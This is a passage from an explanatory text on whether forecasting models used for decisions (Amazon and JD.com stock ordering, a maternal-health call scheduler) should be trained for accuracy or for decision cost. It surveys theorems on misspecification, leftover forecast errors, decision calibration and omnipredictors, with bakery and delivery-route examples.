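### Ordering stock at Amazon and JD.com

SAHELI kept its four probabilities under both kinds of training. Amazon and the Chinese online retailer JD.com have tested networks that output an order directly.

In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained a network at Amazon by replaying past demand, prices and delivery times and adjusting the network to increase the money its orders would have made. For periods when an item had sold out, they estimated the missing demand from the number of people who had viewed its web page. They then randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the network or Amazon's production system, which used a newsvendor rule from the same family as the bakery's. Over 26 weeks, the products assigned to the network had about 12% less stock, give or take six percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue.

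Much of this gain may have come from replacing a poor decision rule. In a replay of 19 weeks of data, the newsvendor rule earned 65% of what perfect foresight would have earned, and the network earned 79%. Madeka and colleagues also tested a version of the rule that adjusted orders for delivery times, and it earned 74%. Adjusting the rule therefore achieved almost two thirds of the improvement while keeping the forecast. The field trial had no group using the adjusted rule, so it couldn't show how much of the 12% a better rule would have produced.

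Amazon's network does not calculate its orders from a demand forecast that a planner could correct. Amazon could show planners a forecast from another system, but that forecast would not explain the network's orders.

JD.com's network produces a sales forecast. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) first train it to predict sales, then freeze that part while a second output learns to copy reference orders. An optimization program chooses these orders by replaying past demand for each possible order size. The researchers then train the whole network on the orders alone and track the forecast error only to monitor training. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards orders that stay close to the reference or beat it in a simulator.

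In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested the network on 331 snack products, covering 3,899 combinations of product and distribution center. Compared with JD.com's existing algorithm, it cut holding costs by 29.95%, shortened stock turnover by 5.27 days and raised the in-stock rate by 2.29%. Holding less stock usually means running out more often, so these results suggest that the network did more than trade availability for lower costs. But the trial lasted only a month, and because it compared two complete systems, it can't separate the effect of training on decisions from the effects of the new network design, the simulator or the reference orders.

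Planners can't change an order by correcting the sales forecast that the network produces, whether or not JD.com displays it, because the order comes from a different output. The same is true of the black-box policy for perishable goods. Planners have more influence through the network's inputs, which include an initial 90-day sales forecast and human targets for stock turnover. Changing these could change the order, but how much depends on what the network has learned. For promotions, engineers can also retrain the network on past orders that reflect expert judgment, though this is much slower than telling a system that road works will halve tomorrow's trade.

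### What staff could check or change

None of these trials measured whether staff could recognize a bad forecast or improve a decision by correcting one. By design, the health workers making calls in the SAHELI pilot did not know which group a mother belonged to. This kept the comparison fair but prevented them from judging one system's choices against another's. In the deployed system, software sends each week's list to the health workers' phones and divides the calls according to their availability. A worker might know that a mother had lent her phone to a relative, which would help predict her chance of listening, but the published description of the process includes no step for entering that information.

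The charity did control the limits on the decision. It discouraged repeated calls to mothers whose listening had not changed, so SAHELI allowed each mother only one call. The call list also excluded mothers who had not answered any recent message. Because these limits applied to the call list, staff could set them without understanding or trusting the four probabilities, and the limits worked under either kind of training.

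Overseers can also check a system that produces no forecast if they can replay its decisions on past data. Amazon's orders have little effect on what customers want, so Madeka and colleagues could test any ordering policy against the same past demand. The replay simplified reality, for example by assuming that suppliers always delivered the full order. Replay is much harder for SAHELI, because a call is meant to change the mother's behavior and the records show only what she did after the choice the charity made. An overseer of SAHELI therefore depends more on forecasts of what would happen with and without a call, but the charity had the least data for the forecast with a call.

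The teams that developed these systems also ran the trials, and they chose outcomes that matter to a charity or a retailer, such as listening, stock and revenue. To measure the value of oversight, they would need to let one group of staff inspect and change the forecasts, give another group the same system without that access, and compare results when the forecasts were wrong.

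## Proofs about when separate training costs nothing

Proofs can isolate the effect of separate training because they hold everything else fixed by assumption, whereas the field trials compared whole systems. Separate training does not make decisions worse when the forecast contains the information needed for the decision and the predictor can represent the true process.

The oldest result of this kind comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. An autopilot, for example, must hold a plane on course using noisy instruments. According to the separation principle, engineers can design the best estimator and the best controller separately, and the combination will be optimal. This holds if the plane responds linearly to the controls, the noise follows a bell curve, and the penalty is quadratic, growing with the square of the deviation and of the steering effort.

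A single correction shows why. Suppose the plane is x metres off course. The instruments give an estimate m, whose error has variance v. The controller shifts the plane by u metres, and r sets the price of steering effort. The expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x+u)^2\right] + r u^2 = (m+u)^2 + v + r u^2$$

The variance v doesn't depend on u, so the best shift is −m/(1+r), the same as if the plane were known to be m metres off course. If r is 1 and the estimate is 10 metres, the controller moves the plane back 5 metres, however precise the estimate is.

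The argument extends to a whole flight because the estimator can subtract the known effect of every past correction, so steering never changes the uncertainty. With bell-curve noise, the best estimator is the Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate with each new reading. Other kinds of noise need a different filter, but the rule for acting on the estimate stays the same. The principle can fail in nonlinear systems. For example, if the instruments worked better at low altitude, altitude would affect v, and a controller that treated the estimate as exact would miss the chance to get better readings by flying lower.

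### When an average is enough

A similar result covers the routing problems in the benchmarks, where total cost is a sum of unit costs. Write c for the unknown unit costs, w for the action and x for the data available beforehand, such as the weather. Liu gives the reason in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c^{\top} w \mid x\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[c \mid x\right]^{\top} w$$

The action is fixed before the costs are known, so it can move outside the average. Suppose one road takes the van 10 or 34 minutes with equal chance, and another always takes 24. The first averages 22 minutes, so it is better for keeping total driving time low, however much it varies. But a deadline makes the cost nonlinear in driving time, so the averages are no longer enough to choose a road. If the bread must arrive within 30 minutes, the second road is better, because the first is late half the time.

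Stock orders are nonlinear in the same way. Suppose demand will be 50 or 150 loaves with equal chance, a missed sale costs €9 and a leftover loaf costs €1. If the shop orders the average demand of 100 loaves, it has 50 leftovers half the time, which cost €50, and 50 missed sales the other half, which cost €450. The average cost is €250. If it orders 150, it has 100 leftovers half the time and no missed sales, so the average cost is €50.

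The extra €200 comes from reducing the forecast to an average, not from separate training. A predictor trained only on past demand could report both possibilities and their probabilities, and the decision rule would then order 150. Decision training could also produce the right order by raising the single number to 150, but that number would be a poor forecast of average demand.

Engineers could instead train a predictor for a different single number, the level that demand has a 90% chance of not exceeding. That level is 150 here, and by the rule from the bakery example it is the best order. The engineers would have to train another predictor when the prices changed.

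Sometimes no forecast of a single outcome leads to the best decision. Suppose a market stall can bring ice cream, which loses €10 on a cold day, or soup, which loses €10 on a hot one. Bringing both costs €2 extra whatever the weather. If hot and cold days are equally likely, bringing both is best, but a forecast of "hot" leads to ice cream and a forecast of "cold" leads to soup. Decision training can't help as long as the forecast has to be one kind of weather. Liu describes similar counterexamples by Er and Liu for shops that stock several products, where no single forecast of demand leads to the best orders.

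*Contextual Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes between learning the whole distribution of outcomes, which contains all the information about chance that the decision needs, and learning the expected cost of each action directly. For the loaves, the second approach would predict average costs of €450, €250 and €50 for orders of 50, 100 and 150. An overseer could check those predictions against the accounts, but the predictions would go out of date whenever a price changed.

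### When the predictor is too simple

Even with the right form of forecast, separation can lead to worse decisions if the predictor is misspecified. Suppose a condition x takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and the true value of acting is 8, 9 and 40 respectively. Acting is worthwhile only if its value exceeds 10, which happens only when x is 3. Suppose also that the predictor must be a straight line in x.

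| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 8 | 9 | 40 | |
| Line with the least squared error | 3 | 19 | 35 | 150 |
| Line that decides correctly | 4 | 8 | 12 | 801 |
| Curve 15x² − 44x + 37 | 8 | 9 | 40 | 0 |

Separate training picks the line with the least squared error. That line forecasts 19 at x = 2, so the system acts and loses 1. Decision training can pick the other line, which leads to the right choice every time even though its forecast of 12 at x = 3 is far below the true 40. More data of the same kind would not improve the first line, because it already fits best.

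The conflict disappears when the predictor can be a curve. The curve in the last row passes through all three points, so it has no forecast error and leads to no wrong decisions. Separate training would find it without using the cost of acting. If the data were noisy, though, three observations would be far too few to trust such a curve.

### Theorems for correct and incorrect models

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove a general version of this contrast. They start with n independent observations, a known cost function and a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the center of a bell curve. Separate training picks the parameters that make the observations most probable. Decision training picks the parameters whose decisions would have had the lowest cost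 on the same observations.

They measure regret against the best decision someone could make if they knew the true probabilities but not the outcome. The order of 150 loaves therefore has no regret, even though it costs €50 on average.

If the family includes the true distribution, regret shrinks toward zero under both kinds of training, roughly in proportion to 1/n. The theorem compares the regrets after multiplying them by n. As n grows, for every threshold t,

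$$P(n R_{\text{separate}} > t) \;\le\; P(n R_{\text{decision}} > t)$$

Separate training is therefore no more likely to produce regret above any given size. This is stronger than a comparison of averages, which could hide a higher risk of very bad decisions.

The proof relies on the shape of the cost near the best decision, which resembles the bottom of a bowl. With one parameter, whose true value is θ₀ and whose estimate is θ̂, regret is approximately

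$$R \approx \tfrac{1}{2} H (\hat{\theta} - \theta_0)^2$$

The curvature H is the same for both kinds of training, so the one that estimates θ more precisely has the lower regret. The Cramér–Rao bound sets a lower limit on the variance of such estimates. Choosing the parameters that make the data most probable reaches that limit in large samples.

Suppose the bakery's demand follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 29 loaves and an unknown center. Separate training estimates the center by averaging past demand. Decision training picks the center whose orders would have cost least, which amounts to setting the order at the 75.5% mark of past demand. That mark depends much more on how many days fell above or below it than on how far away they were. Making so little use of those distances gives the estimate about 1.9 times the variance it has under separate training, so decision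 training needs about 1.9 times as many days of data to reach the same average regret.

The ranking reverses when the family does not include the true distribution. The regret of separate training then settles at a level at least as high as that of decision training, and both levels can be above zero. Elmachtoub and colleagues also analyze a method with no distribution model, which picks the decision that would have had the lowest cost on past data. It ranks last when the family includes the true distribution and first when it does not. But in its basic form it gives one decision for all conditions, so the bread order can't be larger for a sunny Saturday.

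### Models that are nearly correct

The 2023 theorems describe what happens as data grow without limit. In that limit, the ranking flips if the model is wrong by any amount, as every real model is. But a small flaw may not change the ranking until there is a great deal of data, so the theorems don't show that decision training is always better in practice.

The bakery's figures give a sense of how long. Suppose the true standard deviation is 29 loaves, but the engineers have fixed it in the model at 29, 28 or 25. Standard large-sample formulas give the average extra cost per day compared with the best order, in cents:

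| Training | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, assuming 29 (correct) | 11.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Separate, assuming 28 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Separate, assuming 25 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Decision, any of the three | 20.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

If the assumed figure is 28, separate training is still ahead after 1,000 days but later falls behind. If it is 25, the two methods are about level after 100 days, and separate training costs five times as much as decision training after 1,000. Decision training does equally well with all three assumptions because it moves the center of the forecast to compensate. With an assumed figure of 25, it would forecast average demand of about 103 loaves when the true average is 100.

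In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) analyze this trade-off for limited data. They split regret into a permanent part and two parts that shrink as the number of samples n grows, one like 1/√n and the other like 1/n. Decision training is never worse on the permanent and 1/√n parts, which they call its "universal double benefit". The 1/√n part arises because a misspecified model trained separately can settle on parameters that don't minimize regret, where a small error in the parameters changes regret roughly in proportion. Decision training settles on the parameters that give the lowest regret the model can reach, where a small error barely changes it.

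Separate training can still do better on the 1/n part if the model is nearly correct, mainly by making very large regrets less likely. Elmachtoub and colleagues consider this advantage relatively minor once the model is wrong. But the advantage is large in the bakery example at 100 observations, where separate training with an assumed 28 has little more than half the regret of decision training.

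In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare the model's error with the noise in the data. When the error is much smaller than the noise, separate training has the lowest regret, and when it is much larger, separate training has the highest. When the two are similar, separate training has the most bias and the least variance, so either kind of training may have lower regret. They also show that some modelling errors have almost no effect on the decision. In the bakery, a curve of the wrong shape still leads to the right decision if it puts the 75.5% mark in the right place.

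The better choice between the two therefore depends on how large the model's error is, how much data is available, and whether the error affects the decision, not just on whether the model is wrong.

### Faster learning when costs are linear

For linear objectives such as total travel time, separate training can have a larger advantage. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that when the model is correct, the regret of separate training can shrink faster than that of end-to-end training, so its relative advantage grows with the amount of data.

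In their simplest example, the better of two options depends on whether a number x is above or below zero, and the model has to estimate that switching point from noisy costs. The average regret of separate training is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so doubling the data halves it. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations, the regret of decision training fell roughly in proportion to n^(−2/3), so doubling the data cut it by only about 37%. Decision training can't distinguish between switching points that lie between the same two neighboring observations, because they all produce the same decisions on the past data. Separate training also uses the sizes of the costs, which help narrow down the switching point.

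The general result depends on how often the best two options are nearly tied. Hu and colleagues describe this with a number α, which is higher when near-ties are rarer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bounds on regret shrink as

$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/2} \;\text{ for separate training} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)} \;\text{ for decision training}$$

Setting α = 1 gives the rates in the simple example. With α = 0, which allows any number of near-ties, both rates become 1/√n and separate training loses its advantage. Separate training benefits more when near-ties are rare because a reasonably accurate forecast will then almost always lead to the right option.

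They also tested routes across a 5 by 5 grid, with 50 to 1,000 training observations and true costs that followed a fifth-degree polynomial. They used SPO+ in place of exact decision training, which was too hard to compute. Separate training did better than SPO+ when the model included the right polynomial terms. SPO+ did better with a linear model, but its regret could still be high in absolute terms.

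The third model did not contain the true formula but was flexible enough to approximate it closely. Separate training with this model did only slightly worse than with the correct formula, and it beat SPO+. Part of that lead may reflect the difficulty of training SPO+, since the researchers had to switch to a rougher optimization method for it above 500 observations. But that difficulty is also a practical reason to prefer separate training with flexible models.

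### Correct averages that lead to a wrong choice

*A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) interprets the result of Hu and colleagues as suggesting that decision training is mainly useful when the model is misspecified. In *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*, Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021) found an important exception. When the decision rule multiplies two unknowns that tend to rise and fall together, separate training does badly even if every forecast is a perfectly accurate average.

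Suppose a bakery is choosing a depot, and it rains on half of all days. On dry days it makes 10 deliveries, each taking 10 minutes from a depot in the city. On rainy days it makes 30 deliveries, each taking 30 minutes. From a depot on the ring road, every delivery takes 22 minutes in any weather. One predictor correctly forecasts an average of 20 deliveries, and another correctly forecasts an average of 20 minutes from the city depot. Multiplying the two forecasts gives 400 minutes of driving a day, against 440 from the ring road, so the rule picks the city. Driving from the city depot actually takes 100 minutes on dry days and 900 on rainy ones, an average of 500.

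Cameron and colleagues prove that the cost under separate training, divided by the cost under decision training, can grow without limit as the number of unknowns increases. Their proof uses pairs of unknowns in which at least one is always zero, although both have averages above zero. The true cost of using such a pair is zero, but multiplying the averages gives a positive number. The rule therefore avoids some options with zero cost and chooses others with a positive cost, and the extra cost adds up across the pairs. They also prove that the gap disappears if the rule combines the unknowns linearly, or if it multiplies unknowns that are independent once the input data are known.

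In their simulation of 20 customers and 20 possible sites, decision training matched the best attainable result at every level of correlation. Separate training did worse as the positive correlation between demand and travel time increased. Negative correlation made separate training badly overestimate total travel times, but this did much less harm because it still tended to pick the right site.

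The problem in the simulation can be fixed while keeping prediction separate. The researchers found the best attainable result by averaging demand multiplied by travel time in the training data, without any decision training. The bakery could likewise forecast total driving minutes for each depot, or forecast deliveries and travel times separately for dry and rainy days. As with the order of 100 loaves, the form of the forecast caused the problem. Cameron and colleagues had no real data to test how often this happens, but they list bus planning, ride-sharing and supply chains as areas where engineers multiply forecasts of quantities that may both depend on weather or season.

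### What more capable predictors would change

These results suggest that separate training should harm decisions less as predictors improve, because a more capable predictor can represent more of the true process. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a supporting result by Bertsimas and Kallus. Their method forecasts a distribution by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. To forecast demand for a rainy Tuesday, a bakery would use demand on the most similar past days. With enough data, the resulting decisions approach the best possible, even though the method assumes no particular formula for demand.

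A more flexible model does not make up for missing data, however. SAHELI's records contained few weeks that followed a call, so a larger network would still have had little data on the effects of calls. Even with a more accurate forecast of average demand, the shop would still order 100 loaves when it should order 150. Because forecasting a whole distribution takes more data than forecasting an average, Hu and colleagues suggest that learning the decision directly may be more practical for nonlinear costs, provided the decision does not involve too many separate quantities.

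An overseer who wants to follow how the inputs produce a forecast may ask for a shallow decision tree, which splits cases with a few yes-or-no questions. Such a tree is probably misspecified, and Hu and colleagues point out that decision training helps most when the model is misspecified. Separate training may therefore worsen decisions only slightly when the predictor is complex but has a clear output, and more when the predictor is simple enough for people to read. Overseers who mainly want to score and correct forecasts need the clear output more than the readable model.

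The theorems also don't cover most modern neural networks. The basic comparison by Elmachtoub and colleagues assumes a smooth cost function, a single best decision and no more adjustable parameters than the decision has dimensions. For a bakery ordering one kind of bread, that means one parameter, while a neural network may have millions. Many settings of those parameters can give the same forecast, so the proof's argument about estimating them precisely no longer applies. For such networks, the claim that separate training worsens decisions only slightly when predictors are better rests on experiments like the route test.

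Both sets of comparison theorems also assume independent observations from the same process that will generate future outcomes. Sales records distorted by sell-outs break this assumption, and so do road works, since past sales come from a street that was open. Neither kind of training has a guarantee when the street closes, even with a correct model and years of data.

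## Proofs about what a forecast can be used for after training

When a street closes, someone has to correct the forecast, and the correction helps only if the rest of the forecast is accurate. Decision training leaves some forecast errors in place however long it runs, and *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, which introduced the PEAR method, proves which ones.

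### Errors that decision training leaves alone

The forecast error is ĉ − c, the forecast costs minus the true ones. Training on squared error pushes back against every part of that error. Lee, Jin and Lee prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of regret is

$$\nabla_{\hat{c}}\,\text{Regret} = P\,(\hat{c} - c)$$

The matrix P removes every part of the error that could not change the chosen action, then rescales the rest according to how sharply the cost function curves. P depends on which constraints limit the action, such as a fully spent budget.

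Suppose road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 12, and training uses a quadratic penalty of size λ so that the solver can split the van between them. The two shares must add up to one. As long as both roads have a share, the theorem reduces to

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Regret}}{\partial \hat{c}_A} = \frac{(\hat{c}_A - c_A) - (\hat{c}_B - c_B)}{2\lambda}$$

The gradient for B is the same with the opposite sign. An equal error on both roads cancels out, because the van has to take one road or the other, and adding five minutes to both doesn't favor either.

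If the forecasts are 17 minutes for A and 15 for B, the errors are +7 and +3. Training on squared error would lower both forecasts, whereas training on regret lowers A's and raises B's until they reach 15 and 17. The two-minute gap is then correct and the gradient is zero, but both forecasts are five minutes too high.

If the forecasts are so far apart that the solver sends the whole van down one road, regret is flat and the filter removes the entire error. Training therefore leaves a forecast of 1 minute for A and 50 for B unchanged. On route and knapsack problems, PEAR adds back some of the removed error to help training out of such flat regions, but the amount is a tenth the size of the remaining gradient, so it adds nothing when no gradient remains.

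The theorem requires a cost function that curves in every direction, constraints that don't duplicate one another, and a forecast that doesn't fall exactly at a point where a different set of constraints would take effect. An ordinary route choice fails the first condition because its cost is a plain sum, so the example needs the penalty. Lee, Jin and Lee made small changes to the forecasts to test whether the same constraints stayed in effect. On average, 0.30% of the constraints switched on or off in the route task and 0.14% in the knapsack task.

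The theorem also describes only one training case at a time. A predictor uses the same parameters for many cases, so training may still correct an error that makes no difference to Monday's trip if it matters on Tuesday. The theorem doesn't imply that decision training must make a good forecast worse. An exact forecast has a gradient of zero too, so the gradient doesn't push it away from the correct value.

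### Adding a delay to the forecast

These leftover errors matter when the manager has information that the system lacks. Suppose she learns that road A has a five-minute delay, so the true times are now 15 and 12 minutes. She adds five minutes to the forecast for A and applies the decision rule again. On an ordinary day, all four forecasts in the table lead to the right road, with zero regret and zero SPO+ loss.

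| Original forecast for A and B | Forecast after her correction | Road chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 (accurate) | 15 and 12 | B | 0 |
| 15 and 17 | 20 and 17 | B | 0 |
| 1 and 50 | 6 and 50 | A | 3 |
| 10 and 16 | 15 and 16 | A | 3 |

Her information is correct in every row, but it helps only if the forecast gets the difference between the roads right. She would probably distrust a forecast of 1 and 50 minutes. The forecast of 10 and 16 is more dangerous because it looks reasonable and is exactly right for the road the van usually takes. She could never find the error on B from the van's own log.

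The forecast of 15 and 17 minutes still works after this correction, but not after another. If a third road opens with a known time of 14 minutes, the rule will choose it over A, which adds four minutes to the trip. Whether an error is harmless therefore depends on how the manager wants to use the forecast.

Training on enough different decisions would remove these errors, because only an accurate forecast would have zero regret on all of them. If the training data had included the same trip with every possible delay on A, only forecasts with the correct two-minute gap would have had zero regret in every case. Adding a third road with every possible travel time would also have ruled out forecasts with the correct gap but the wrong travel times.

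### One hypothesis, many decisions

Philosophers of science had a similar debate in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. He would leave decisions to the people who must act, because one hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict suits both. If the scientist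 reports a 99% probability that the batch is safe, each can apply their own standard.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so has already judged the evidence sufficient. His objection applies to some extent to prediction systems, because engineers must decide how much error to tolerate before they release one. But that decision can be much less specific than a decision about who should get the vaccine.

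Jeffrey's proposal also leaves the doctor with a practical problem. She needs some reason to believe the number.

### Why users can take a calibrated forecast at face value

Calibration provides such a reason. A forecaster is fully calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a given forecast, the average outcome equals that forecast. Write f(X) for the forecast made from the data X, and Y for the outcome, with 1 meaning that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Then for every forecast value v,

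$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid f(X) = v\right] = v$$

Suppose road A takes 10 minutes, or 30 if a drawbridge is up, and road B always takes 15. If p is the probability that the bridge is up, A takes 10 + 20p minutes on average, so it is the better road when p is below 25%. If the forecast is calibrated, the bridge is up on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and A averages 16 minutes on those days. A rule that uses only the forecast must treat those days alike, so it does best by choosing B. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast value, so no rule based only on the forecast can do better, on average, than acting as if the forecast were true.

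This argument holds however the user values the outcomes, provided she wants the best average result. This is why Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, call full calibration the classical standard for a forecast that decision-makers can trust.

A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. Suppose the bridge never goes up on half the days and has a 40% chance of going up on the others. A forecaster who says 20% every day is calibrated, but the van always takes A and averages 14 minutes. A forecaster who says 0% or 40%, depending on the type of day, is also calibrated, and the average drops to 12.5 minutes. An overseer therefore needs to check accuracy as well as calibration. If she has seen the bridge's schedule, she may also do better than by following the forecast, since the guarantee covers only decision rules that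 use the forecast alone.

### Too many possible forecasts to check

Full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster rounds every probability to the nearest 10%. With two outcomes, there are 11 possible forecasts, and an overseer can collect enough cases of each. With seven outcomes, there are 8,008, and with 20 outcomes, about 20 million.

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that no test can get around this. They compare two worlds for a predictor with a huge number of equally common forecasts, all far apart. In one, each outcome is a fresh random draw from the stated probabilities, so the forecasts are calibrated. In the other, an outcome is drawn at random the first time a forecast appears, and that same outcome follows the forecast every time after.

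The forecasts in the second world are badly miscalibrated, but the data look the same in both worlds until some forecast appears twice. With a million possible forecasts, an even chance of a repeat takes about 1,200 cases. The number of well-separated forecasts grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and so does the amount of data needed for the test.

An easier check is to test the forecasts for one outcome at a time. Among images with a 40% forecast for "cat", for example, 40% should show a cat. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum point out that forecasts that pass this check can still mislead someone who wants to know whether an image shows either a cat or a dog. The forecasts for cats and for dogs can each pass while their sum is wrong. Among images with a 40% forecast for each, the sum is 80%, but perhaps only 60% show either animal. Each forecast can still pass because the errors run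 the other way on images where the two forecasts differ. A hospital that gives the same treatment for two diseases would have the same problem.

### Calibration for particular decisions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed checking only the differences that could affect a decision. Under decision calibration, in the version that Kiyani and colleagues use, the forecasts must be right on average over all the cases in which they lead to the same action. For every action a,

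$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the forecast favors } a\}\,(Y - f(X))\right] = 0$$

Here Y can be a list of quantities, such as the travel times on both roads. Decision calibration requires more than decision training does. A daily forecast of 1 minute for A and 50 for B has zero regret but is not decision calibrated, because on the days when the rule picks A, the true times are 10 minutes for A and 12 for B.

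Zhao, Kim and colleagues give two guarantees for any user who chooses among a limited number of actions and whose losses depend only on the action and the outcome. The user cannot do better by using a decision rule designed for someone else's losses, and she can use the forecasts to estimate her average loss before any outcomes are known. A reliable advance estimate is useful to a hospital, for example, because it may never learn what happened to some of its patients. Both guarantees apply to averages over many patients, not to any particular patient.

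The data required grow only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of outcomes and the desired precision. The method starts with an existing predictor and searches for the division of forecasts among actions that reveals the largest average errors. It shifts the forecasts to remove those errors, then repeats the search. Apart from sampling error, these changes never increase the forecasts' squared error, so the method makes forecasts useful for decisions without the loss of accuracy that decision training can cause.

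The researchers tested the adjustment on a predictor that assigns photographs of skin lesions to seven categories, with a hospital choosing whether to treat. The hospital's actual losses were generally much higher than the forecasts implied before the adjustment, but nearly matched them afterwards. Across 500 randomly generated sets of losses, the adjustment narrowed this gap but improved the decisions only slightly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it still helped with 1,000 categories, but it helped less and was more prone to overfitting, even when 40,000 images were used for the adjustment.

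Computing time is another obstacle. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that no algorithm can do the search in polynomial time if certain random logic problems are as hard as researchers believe. Zhao, Kim and colleagues therefore use an approximate search that may miss the largest errors.

The difficulty comes from sharp cutoffs, such as treating every patient whose risk is above 20%. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum replace these with gradual cutoffs. Their version guarantees that the forecast for any group of outcomes, such as "cat or dog", is close to a calibrated one. For a fixed permitted error, the data and computing time needed grow at most polynomially with the number of outcomes, but halving that error roughly squares the bound on both.

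### When to trust a partly calibrated forecast

Kiyani and colleagues ask how a cautious user should act if all she knows about a forecast is which calibration tests it passes. She considers every world in which the forecast would pass those tests, then chooses the decision rule with the best average result in the worst of these worlds.

They prove that if the forecast is decision calibrated for her problem, the cautious rule is to act as if the forecast were true. Decision calibration guarantees that following the forecast gives the average result it predicts in every world that fits the tests. In one of those worlds the forecasts are fully calibrated, and no rule based on them can do better there, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

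This promise is weaker than full calibration's, and it may not hold after a manager's correction. In an extreme example, road B always takes 12 minutes and its forecast is correct. The forecast for road A is 6 minutes on half the days, when A takes 13, and 10 minutes on the other half, when it takes 3. The van always takes A. Its forecast and true times both average 8 minutes, so the forecasts are decision calibrated. Someone who knew this pattern of errors could take B whenever the forecast for A was 6, and the average true time would drop to 7.5 minutes.

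Now the manager adds a five-minute delay to A. On days when the original forecast was 6 minutes, the corrected forecast is 11, so the van takes A, and the trip takes 18 minutes. On the other days, the corrected forecast is 15, so the van takes B, although A would have taken 8. The trips average 15 minutes, but they would average 12 if the van always took B regardless of the forecast.

The forecast failed because nobody had calibrated it for the choice with a delay. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a single forecast can serve several decision problems if it passes the tests for all of them. Engineers could therefore treat a likely correction as another decision problem and add its tests. In this example, the 6-minute forecasts would fail the added tests, because they are the only ones that still favor A after the delay, and A actually takes 13 minutes on those days. Each decision adds one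 test per action, but someone has to think of the correction in advance.

When a forecast falls short of decision calibration, the cautious rule uses less of its detail. Many engineers sort forecasts into bins and correct the average of each bin. If that is the only guarantee, the user should treat every forecast in a bin as the bin's average. Suppose the bin for forecasts between 20% and 40% that the drawbridge is up has an average of 28%. With a forecast of 22%, the user would normally send the van down A, but under the cautious rule the user treats the forecast as 28% and chooses B. If the forecasts are right only on average over all days, the user always uses the overall average.

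Separate training provides one guarantee without extra work. If a network with a linear final layer has finished training on squared error, its errors have no overall correlation with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues derived a cautious rule from this fact and tested it on staffing for a bike-sharing service and on housing investments. In ordinary conditions, the rule earned less than acting directly on the forecast (0.463 against 0.474 on the bike data and 0.207 against 0.216 on the housing data). When the researchers altered the outcomes to do the most harm to direct use of the forecast, the rule earned more (0.412 against 0.393 on the bike data and 0.166 against 0.155 on the housing data).

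The cautious rule therefore did about 2% and 4% worse in ordinary conditions, and about 5% and 7% better in the bad ones. But the altered outcomes still satisfied the calibration guarantee, so the test doesn't show how the rule would do if a closed street made the guarantee false.

### One predictor for costs chosen later

Jeffrey's scientist doesn't know who will use the probability. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) set out to train a predictor for this situation. One of their examples is a predictor of whether a person has an infectious disease. A 3% risk might be low enough for a walk outside but too high for a shift in a nursing home. A future treatment could require a threshold that nobody has considered yet.

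An omnipredictor is a single predictor p that serves every cost function ℓ in a large family. Once a user has chosen her costs, a simple formula k converts each prediction into the best action for those costs, with no more data or training. For an outcome y that either happens or doesn't, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),\, y)\right] \;\le\; \min_{h \in H} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h(x),\, y)\right] + \varepsilon$$

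H is a set of comparison rules that map the data x directly to an action, such as all linear rules. Decisions based on the omnipredictor do almost as well as the best rule in H, with a shortfall of at most ε, even if that rule was trained specifically for the user's loss function.

Omnipredictors are a strong answer to the problem of misspecified models. When both methods fit a straight line, training a forecast separately can lead to greater loss than training directly for the decision. An omnipredictor avoids all but ε of that extra loss, even though it is trained without the loss function being specified. To do this, it has to be more complex than the rules it is compared with, and Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues show that it generally cannot be one of those rules. An overseer can therefore reuse the forecast, but she may not be able to follow how the predictor produces it.

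The method relies on multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated both overall and within each of many overlapping groups. It applies to convex loss functions, which rise at a steady or increasing rate as the action moves away from the best one. The paper shows that multicalibration may not be enough for other loss functions.

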